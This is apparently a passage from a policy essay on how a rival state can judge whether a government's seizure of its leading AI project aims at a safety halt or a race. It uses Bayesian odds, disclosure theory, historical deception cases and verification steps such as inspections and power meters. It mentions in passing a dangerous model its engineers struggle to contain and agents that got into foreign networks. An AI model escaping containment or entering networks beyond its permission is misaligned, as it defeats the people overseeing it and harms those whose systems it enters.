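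| Sabotage | Where the weights are and who guards them | Meter readings from sites without weights |
| Legal limits | Trade secrets and classified findings | The law that applies, and when the limit ends |
| Not knowing yet | Nothing | The date by which it will report |

Fear of theft doesn't explain why a government would hide the electricity use of a cluster it says is switched off. But a government may hide more than it needs to, as Washington did in June when it gave no details of the weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. An analyst who took the missing details as proof of a military purpose would have been wrong.

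### Whether people treat silence as bad news

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the unravelling argument in a laboratory in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round, one player saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or say nothing, but couldn't lie. The second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. If both had reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom describe, the first player would have shown every number above 1, and the second would have guessed 1 when shown nothing.

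Players showed nearly all their 4s and 5s but often hid a 2. When a player showed nothing, the guesses averaged about 2, which was too high, so players gained by hiding low numbers. Guessers tended to be too trusting unless they got repeated feedback about the true numbers.

Film studios seem to benefit from the same mistake. Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported in *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012) that when studios withheld films from critics before release, those films earned 10% to 30% more in the United States than comparable films. Many filmgoers failed to treat the absence of reviews as a warning.

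Intelligence agencies are unlikely to be as trusting as the laboratory players, who had no history with each other and lost only a little money by trusting too much. Intelligence officers study adversaries for a living and remember the threats they missed. They are more likely to be too suspicious and forget that some governments can't prove what they have done. Political leaders may be too trusting, like the filmgoers, particularly if they want a summit to go well. Neither group will have much chance to learn, because no government gets repeated feedback on how to interpret a seized AI project.

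### The missing physics papers of 1942

The best-known case of correctly inferring a secret project from silence is that of Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves. Early in 1942, while serving as a junior air force officer, he searched foreign journals in a Voronezh library for responses to the discovery. He found none, and the leading American and British nuclear physicists seemed to have stopped publishing on fission altogether. Flyorov concluded that their governments were secretly working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin.

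He was right, and the silence was good evidence because it broke a strong pattern. Physicists had published nearly 100 papers on fission in 1939, and it was unlikely that so many people in several countries had all lost interest in such an exciting subject at once. Stalin approved a small research programme that September, but the letter was only one influence on him, because Soviet spies had already sent reports of British bomb research.

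Flyorov's timing also helped. American physicists began to hold back papers in 1940, mainly to keep them from German scientists. The government was then spending little on the subject and had not decided to build a bomb, so someone who drew Flyorov's conclusion that summer would have imagined a project far larger than the real one. The missing papers were evidence that people thought the work was important, and dangerous in the wrong hands, but not of what those people intended to do with it.

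A foreign analyst can probably learn less from missing papers on how to build AI models than from missing papers on how to control AI or check that a halt is being observed. The leading companies already keep many of their training methods secret, so new secrecy would be harder to notice. A government that stopped a dangerous project would also suppress papers on how to build the model, just as a racing government would. But a government that wants everyone to slow down has good reason to publish research on control and on checking a halt. If those papers disappear as well, the analyst should become more suspicious that the takeover is meant to win a race.

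### Iraq's missing proof

Iraq is an example of a government that got rid of something dangerous and couldn't prove it. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles under international supervision. In the summer of 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of them on its own, kept poor records, and admitted to some of this only the following year. Until 1995 it denied ever having made biological weapons.

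On 27 January 2003 the chief UN inspector, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that Iraq claimed to have produced about 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed it in 1991, but that there was no convincing evidence of the destruction. American intelligence agencies had already judged that Iraq still had biological and chemical weapons, and the United States invaded in March. Its investigators found no stockpiles. They later reported that Iraqi scientists had dumped some of the anthrax near one of Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991 and kept quiet about it for years because they feared his reaction.

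In Dye's terms, Iraq had made itself a government that cannot disclose. American analysts reasoned as if it could have produced proof and chose not to. Their reasoning was partly excusable, because Iraq had lied for years and often behaved as if it had something to hide, for example by obstructing inspectors. But they gave too little weight to the possibility that the evidence no longer existed.

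A government that stops an AI project in secret could easily repeat Iraq's mistake of destroying the evidence that would clear it. Its engineers might wipe the machines to stop a dangerous model from spreading and erase the training logs in the process. A year later, the government couldn't show when the last run ended. So it should preserve the logs on the first day, even if it isn't ready to show them to anyone. It could give a neutral country a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each log, which reveals nothing useful by itself. If the government later releases a log, anyone can use the hash to confirm that officials haven't altered it since the takeover.

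### Believing the worst and preparing for it

A rival doesn't have to believe that a silent government is racing in order to take precautions. Suppose that failing to respond to a race would cost the rival 100, and that a hedge costing 10 would prevent the whole loss. The hedge is worthwhile whenever:

probability of a race × 100 > 10

So the rival should hedge if it puts the probability of a race above 10%. Even a defence ministry that is 85% sure the takeover is meant to slow AI should hedge, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. To the other government, this hedging looks like disbelief. Its officials, having stopped their own project, may conclude that nothing they do will persuade the rival, even though the rival largely believes them.

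The 10% threshold assumes that hedging does no harm when the takeover is sincere. A quiet precaution, such as better network defences, comes close to that. A crash programme to build a stronger model doesn't, because it could persuade the other government to start racing again. Suppose the crash programme also costs 10 and prevents the whole loss, but costs the rival another 40 if the takeover was sincere. With p as the probability of a race, the rival should start the programme only if:

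100p > 10 + 40(1 − p)

which means p must be above about 36%.

The rival's estimate therefore affects how it hedges more than whether it hedges. In the earlier example, the government admitted the rival's engineers to every large site within a month, which raised the rival's estimate of the probability of a safety motive from 20% to 67% and left a 33% chance of a race. On these figures, the rival should drop its crash programme but keep its quiet precautions. The end of the crash programme would be a large gain for a government trying to slow AI.

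### Sabotage as a response to silence

The most dangerous way for a rival to hedge is to attack the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance rather than accept it. Spies might tamper with training runs, hackers might attack data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort armed forces might bomb them. The three expect this threat to deter such bids, and call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also warn that a government-run "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence would provoke such attacks. A project seized to slow AI would look much the same to a rival if the government put it under guard and didn't explain why.

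Silence can be enough to make sabotage seem sensible to a rival. Suppose the rival would lose 100 in a race, and sabotage would prevent 90 of that loss but cause a loss of 60, mostly through the risk of retaliation. Suppose also that, unlike in the earlier example, a hedge that causes a loss of 10 would prevent only 30. If p is the probability of a race, the expected gain is 90p − 60 from sabotage and 30p − 10 from the hedge, so sabotage is the better choice when p is above 83%. A rival that starts at 80% would choose the hedge. But if 80% of racing governments and 50% of safety-motivated ones would say nothing, silence raises the probability to 86%, which makes sabotage the better choice.

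These numbers are invented, and the rival would never attack if retaliation would do it more harm. But they show that a suspicious rival may be close to attacking before the takeover begins, so weak evidence could be enough to persuade it.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage can keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states can't see each other's progress well enough, so they may miss a real breakthrough or attack over one that never happened. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI progress is gradual and has no obvious line to cross. Sabotage might also only delay a project that keeps copies of its work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence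 can tolerate a good deal of uncertainty.

Arnold's objection is especially serious after an unexplained takeover. Uncertainty may well make a government hesitate before it starts a race, but it doesn't protect a government that has already stopped and can't show it. Attacking that government would gain the rival nothing, since there is no training to interrupt, and could do great harm. If the project holds a model that its own engineers struggle to contain, a cyberattack might disable the controls on it.

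### What a private message could do

A government worried about panic or theft could explain itself to its rival without telling the public. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel that might carry such a message. The Chinese commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two countries had already held a first dialogue on AI during trade talks that month (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After the Washington summit, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China "in November 2026".

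Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear what would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments still hadn't said by 17 November who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. The article cited Christopher LaRoche's warning in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

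It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose purpose was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents met for about an hour on 19 November and discussed AI. Xi called for closer communication on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed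 that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these accounts mentions a session of the dialogue or a working channel. Officials often hold technical talks without announcing them, so the omission proves little. But China's commerce ministry publicized the September session within days, and both governments had promised another by the end of November. The omission therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the next session was delayed, or that the presidents' conversation replaced it.

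The two governments would also treat any message with considerable distrust. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington again tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China. Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had warned in September that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

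Even if the channel worked, a racing government could easily send a private message saying "we have stopped." That message would be less convincing than a public promise, because voters can't punish a president for breaking a promise they never heard. But a government can privately send evidence it wouldn't publish, such as a description of the accident or readings from its power meters. If the accident involved agents that got into foreign networks, the rival might be able to compare the description with its own records.

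A working channel for private disclosure would also make silence stronger evidence of racing. In the example of the five governments, disclosing publicly meant losing 70 points, so every government stayed quiet and the rival learned nothing from silence. If disclosing privately meant losing only 10, every government that had slowed down would use the channel, and silence would mean full-speed training. A government that means to slow AI should therefore want the channel to exist, but it would then have to use it to avoid being mistaken for one that is racing.

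For the details, a Cold War agreement is a better model than the September announcement. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to give advance notice of some missile launches. Each side therefore knew in advance what it had to report. An AI agreement could explicitly require governments to report takeovers, since a takeover isn't obviously an "incident" and officials might spend days arguing about whether to report it.

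A crisis channel only helps if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A government planning a safety-motivated takeover should use more than one route to reach its rival, including its embassy and a third country that both sides trust.

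The first message should go out within hours of the takeover, preferably before the news leaks. It should name the project, describe in general terms what went wrong, list the training that has stopped and the work that continues, and give a date for the first evidence the rival can check. Two weeks would be reasonable for meter readings. The government should then report every week, even when nothing has changed. Regular reports would give the rival a pattern like the one Flyorov had in the physics journals, so it would notice quickly if a report failed to arrive.

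## Working through two takeovers that look alike at first

Suppose two governments each seize their country's leading AI project, and both announce that the model is dangerous and that the state is taking control to protect the public. In each case, an analyst in a rival state follows events for 90 days, starting with a 20% probability that the motive is safety. The evidence is the same in both cases for the first month, then differs.

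### Ninety days of evidence

A series of updates is easiest to follow in odds, which here are the probability of a safety motive divided by the probability of a race motive. A 20% probability of a safety motive gives odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. The analyst multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new observation, then divides the final odds by one plus those odds to get back to a probability. All the ratios here are illustrative.

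| Case and day | What the analyst learns | Ratio | Odds | Probability of a safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, day 1 | The order gives public safety as its purpose | 1.2 | 0.30 | 23% |
| Both, day 12 | Power use at the main cluster falls by two-thirds | 1.5 | 0.45 | 31% |
| Both, day 25 | The government tightens export controls on the rival | 0.5 | 0.225 | 18% |
| A, day 40 | The government admits the rival's inspectors | 5 | 1.125 | 53% |
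| A, day 65 | It bars its armed forces from using the model | 3 | 3.375 | 77% |
| B, day 40 | The government refuses inspections | 0.4 | 0.09 | 8% |
| B, day 65 | It moves the project's staff to classified work | 0.5 | 0.045 | 4% |

The fall in power use gets only 1.5 because a racing government might also stop training for a few weeks, for example to move the chips to a military network. The export controls get 0.5, lower than the 0.8 used earlier for any new measure against the rival, because they end all sales of advanced chips and include no offer to relax the controls.

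In case A, the inspectors arrive on day 40. The analyst would give an offer to admit them within a month a ratio of 8, but uses 5 here because a racing government would have had longer to prepare. The military ban would have had a ratio of 6 if it had been in the first order. It came on day 65, when the armed forces could already have copied the model, so the analyst uses 3.

In case B, the rival asked only for power meters and a chip count, which an honest government could usually allow. The staff transfer is weaker evidence than it looks, because a government might also classify research on controlling a dangerous model.

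After 25 days, the analyst is slightly more suspicious than at the start, because the export controls have outweighed the two favourable observations.

### The item that moves the result most

Inspections matter most in both cases. The table shows how the 77% in case A changes when the analyst leaves out one item at a time.

| Item left out of case A | Probability of a safety motive |
|---|---|
| Inspectors admitted | 40% |
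| Armed forces barred | 53% |
| Fall in power use | 69% |
| Wording of the order | 74% |
| New export controls | 87% |

If the government in case A had refused inspections and done everything else the same, the analyst would have ended at 21%. The last row is useful to a government that wants to be believed, because it shows that holding back the export controls could have raised the rival's estimate by ten points without the government giving up any chips.

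A more sceptical analyst might think the wording worthless, and choose ratios of 1.2 for the power use, 0.4 for the export controls, 2.5 for the inspectors and 1.5 for the military ban. Case A then comes out very differently:

0.25 × 1 × 1.2 × 0.4 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 0.45, or a probability of 31%

Both analysts are being reasonable, but they would give opposite advice. On the earlier figures, a crash programme is justified if the chance of a race is above 36%, so only the sceptic would recommend one.

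The two analysts disagree most about inspections. Both might expect 40% of safety-motivated governments to admit inspectors by day 40, but one expects 8% of racing governments to do so and the other expects 16%. They differ because they disagree about how many racing governments would have a second large cluster, so instead of arguing about motives, they could ask their intelligence service to look harder for a second cluster.

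### Counting one fact several times

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each observation adds something new. Suppose a satellite team reports the fall in power use, and a newspaper and an allied intelligence service repeat its finding. An analyst who multiplied by 1.5 for each of the three reports, rather than once, would put case A at 88% instead of 77%.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and cites several experiments in which people made it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) illustrates it with Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same newspaper to check it. Two different newspapers that relied on the same wire service would be slightly better evidence, but not as good as two that had each sent a reporter.

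Even a slight overlap between sources can greatly weaken the evidence. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) works through an example from qualitative research, where several observations may come from one interview or from documents that quote each other. If the observations are independent, they favour one hypothesis by 20.67 to 1. A correlation of 0.02 between them lowers that ratio to 13.78, and a correlation of 0.30 lowers it to 2.21. An analyst who initially gave the hypothesis a 20% probability would raise it to 84% using the highest ratio and to 36% using the lowest.

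Acts that the same officials planned as a package can overlap too. A racing government that admitted inspectors to deceive its rival would probably also announce a military ban, so the ban might count for only 1.5, which would put case A at 63%.

The analyst should trace each report to the person or instrument that made the original observation, and use one ratio for all reports with the same origin.

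### Staged evidence

A government that knows what its rival is watching can arrange what the rival sees. In December 1995, American analysts spotted preparations for a nuclear test in satellite images of Pokhran, India's test site. *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) recounts that the US ambassador showed the Indian government some of the images to persuade it to stop. India suspended the preparations, but it had learned which signs the Americans looked for.

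In 1998, Indian crews at Pokhran worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking place by dawn. They hid the test shafts under camouflage netting, and visiting scientists wore military fatigues. More than a thousand miles away, at a missile range the United States also watched, India disguised preparations for a small missile test as preparations for a much bigger one. The United States reportedly concentrated its satellites on the missile range. India tested three nuclear devices on 11 May, taking Washington completely by surprise.

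Heat from a known data centre could become the same kind of sign. If every racing government learned to power down its main cluster and train elsewhere, a fall in power use would be as likely in a race as in a slowdown. Its ratio would then be 1, and case A would end at 69%.

Heuer's *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981) cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where a state attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited something the victim already believed. Heuer concludes that reinforcing a belief is much easier than changing one. This gives some protection to a rival that already expects a race, because a racing government would have to change the rival's mind to pass its takeover off as a slowdown.

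But that protection also works against honest governments. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy obtained detailed plans for an attack beforehand. The enemy believed all five of the forged plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that Egyptian President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was probably a trick to hide preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979.

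Telling analysts to be more alert to deception may not help, because they tend to dismiss whatever doesn't fit their existing view, and almost any observation can fit a theory of deception. Heuer suggests asking what an enemy's plan to deceive would require and whether an observer could expect to see it. In case A, that means looking for a second cluster. If a thorough search finds none, the inspections deserve more weight.

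### Motives that change, and governments that think differently

The analyst's 77% estimate that the government is motivated by safety applies to the first 90 days. Suppose one in five safety-motivated governments switches to racing within a year, after an election or a setback abroad, and no racing government switches to safety. Without new evidence, the analyst's estimate should fall to 62% by the end of that year.

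The analyst should discount the military ban as soon as the government changes, because the new government could easily lift it. But inspections provide new evidence for as long as they continue.

Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that a foreign government reasons as they would. This habit is called mirror-imaging, and Jack Davis, a longtime CIA analyst, discussed it in an essay that Bruce (2016) introduced in *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis*. In 1973, CIA analysts saw Egypt and Syria mobilizing but thought that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not start a war he was likely to lose. They expected him to wait until Egypt had rebuilt its air force. Sadat had encouraged that belief, but he planned to hold off Israeli aircraft with Soviet missiles instead. On 6 October, hours after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger learned that war had begun, the CIA told him that war was unlikely.

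The analysts' supervisor later told Davis that they had decided not to panic until they saw "X". When X happened, they waited for "Y", and then for "Z", and by then the war had started. An analyst waiting for proof of a race, or of a halt, can keep moving the threshold in the same way unless it is written down.

Mirror-imaging can distort the ratios themselves. An analyst from a very secretive state might find it unthinkable that a racing government would let foreign engineers into its data centres, and estimate that 2% of such governments would do so instead of 8%. The ratio for inspections would then be 20 instead of 5, and case A would end at 93%, so the secrecy at home would make the analyst too trusting. Someone who knows the seizing government well, such as a former diplomat there, should therefore check the ratios.

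### What leaders and intelligence services relied on

The people who read the analyst's report may not use the evidence this way. Yarhi-Milo went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to find out how governments had judged their adversaries' intentions. The resulting 2013 article and 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*, cover British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies.

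Yarhi-Milo's "selective attention" theory explained the three cases best. According to this theory, leaders favour evidence that is vivid or fits their own beliefs, while intelligence services favour what they are best at measuring. The other two theories were that observers judge an adversary by its armed forces, or by costly acts such as withdrawing troops.

Carter's advisers interpreted the same Soviet acts differently. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, saw Soviet involvement in Ethiopia as part of a larger design, while Secretary of State Cyrus Vance saw opportunism. The invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 convinced Carter that the Soviet Union was expansionist. The invasion was large and costly, but Carter also felt betrayed by Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, with whom he thought he had reached an understanding in Vienna that June. Vance still thought the Soviet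 motive was mainly defensive.

Reagan changed his mind in the spring of 1988, after Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan and Gorbachev proposed competitive elections. He also relied on his impressions of Gorbachev from four summits. He was impressed when Moscow began granting exit permits to people whose names he had privately given Gorbachev, although Moscow gave up little by doing so. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, never accepted that any of Gorbachev's acts showed a change in Soviet aims.

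British Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain met Hitler in September 1938 and thought he was "a man who could be relied upon". He gave up that view only after Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia the following March. Sir Robert Vansittart, a senior Foreign Office official, had distrusted Hitler from the start and had seen the danger by 1934.

The intelligence services mostly counted weapons. The British chiefs of staff estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. American agencies treated Gorbachev's initiatives as tactical and did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan did. They also sometimes counted the same evidence twice, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces and then treating those estimates as evidence of intentions.

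Yarhi-Milo did not try to establish which observers were right, and all three cases involve Western democracies judging authoritarian states. Beijing might judge an American takeover differently. Still, the cases suggest that a government that takes over an AI project has to convince both the rival's intelligence service and its leader. An intelligence service trusts evidence like meter readings and chip counts, but the leader may care more about a meeting, or about whether the government does something the leader personally asked for.

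The rival's leader could repeat Chamberlain's mistake of trusting a good impression from a meeting. A president who meant to race would try just as hard to seem sincere as an honest one, so that impression should have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

### The order in which a sincere government should act

A government that wants to slow AI should start with the actions that would most hurt a government trying to win the race and that its rival can check soonest. It can leave promises, speeches and laws for later.

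| When | What the government does | What the rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Switches off large training clusters at every company and military laboratory, cancels chip orders, bars military use, saves the logs and tells the rival directly | Heat from the clusters |
| Days 2–14 | Lets the rival's engineers choose sites, count and seal the idle chips, and fit power meters | Serial numbers, seals and readings |
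| Days 15–30 | Disables a quarter of the training chips in front of the engineers | The damaged equipment |
| Days 31–45 | Arranges a meeting between the two leaders and publishes the training plans it has abandoned | Partly, by comparing the plans with the chip orders |
| Days 46–90 | Asks the legislature to make the limits law and offers further cuts if the rival matches them | The vote, and the terms of the offer |

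The leaders should speak on the first day, but a meeting will achieve more after the engineers have reported. In Reagan's case, personal trust and actions that required sacrifice reinforced each other. A leader who is persuaded at the meeting will also find it easier to convince others at home if the intelligence service has its own evidence.

Early steps are stronger evidence of a safety motive than late ones, because a racing government needs time to prepare a hidden site before it can safely open the others. Perhaps 20% of safety-motivated governments and 2% of racing ones could admit inspectors by day 10, a ratio of 10. By day 60, perhaps 60% and 20% could, a ratio of 3. Starting from the 18% that both cases reached after the shared evidence, early admission would raise the probability of a safety motive to 69%, and late admission only to 40%. If the ratios did not change over time, the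 order of the steps would make no difference, and the government in case A would end at 77% whether it admitted inspectors on day 10 or day 80.

An early inspection also leaves less time unaccounted for. If 100,000 chips kept running, they could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP before inspectors arrived on day 10. If inspectors arrived on day 80, the chips could have done about 2.8 × 10^26, enough for a very large training run. Inspectors who arrived that late could confirm that the chips were off, but would have to trust the government's logs for most of the period that worries the rival.

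First impressions are another reason to hurry. Heuer argues that people absorb small pieces of new information into what they already believe, without asking what the pieces mean together. He advises anyone trying to change an opponent's mind to start with strong, obvious evidence and follow it quickly with more. He was writing about deception, but an honest government faces the same problem. If it released one modest reassurance a month, the rival could explain each one away.

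The rival will also be making decisions during those 90 days. If it hears nothing convincing in the first two weeks, it may start a crash programme, hire people and promise its generals a stronger model. Good evidence on day 80 might change the analyst's estimate, but by then the programme would have its own budget and defenders.

A government that has wasted the first month should disable some of its training chips at once, let the rival choose which, and help the rival search for a second cluster, rather than simply start at the top of the list. The rival will suspect that the government spent the month hiding chips, so counting the ones that remain will be less convincing.
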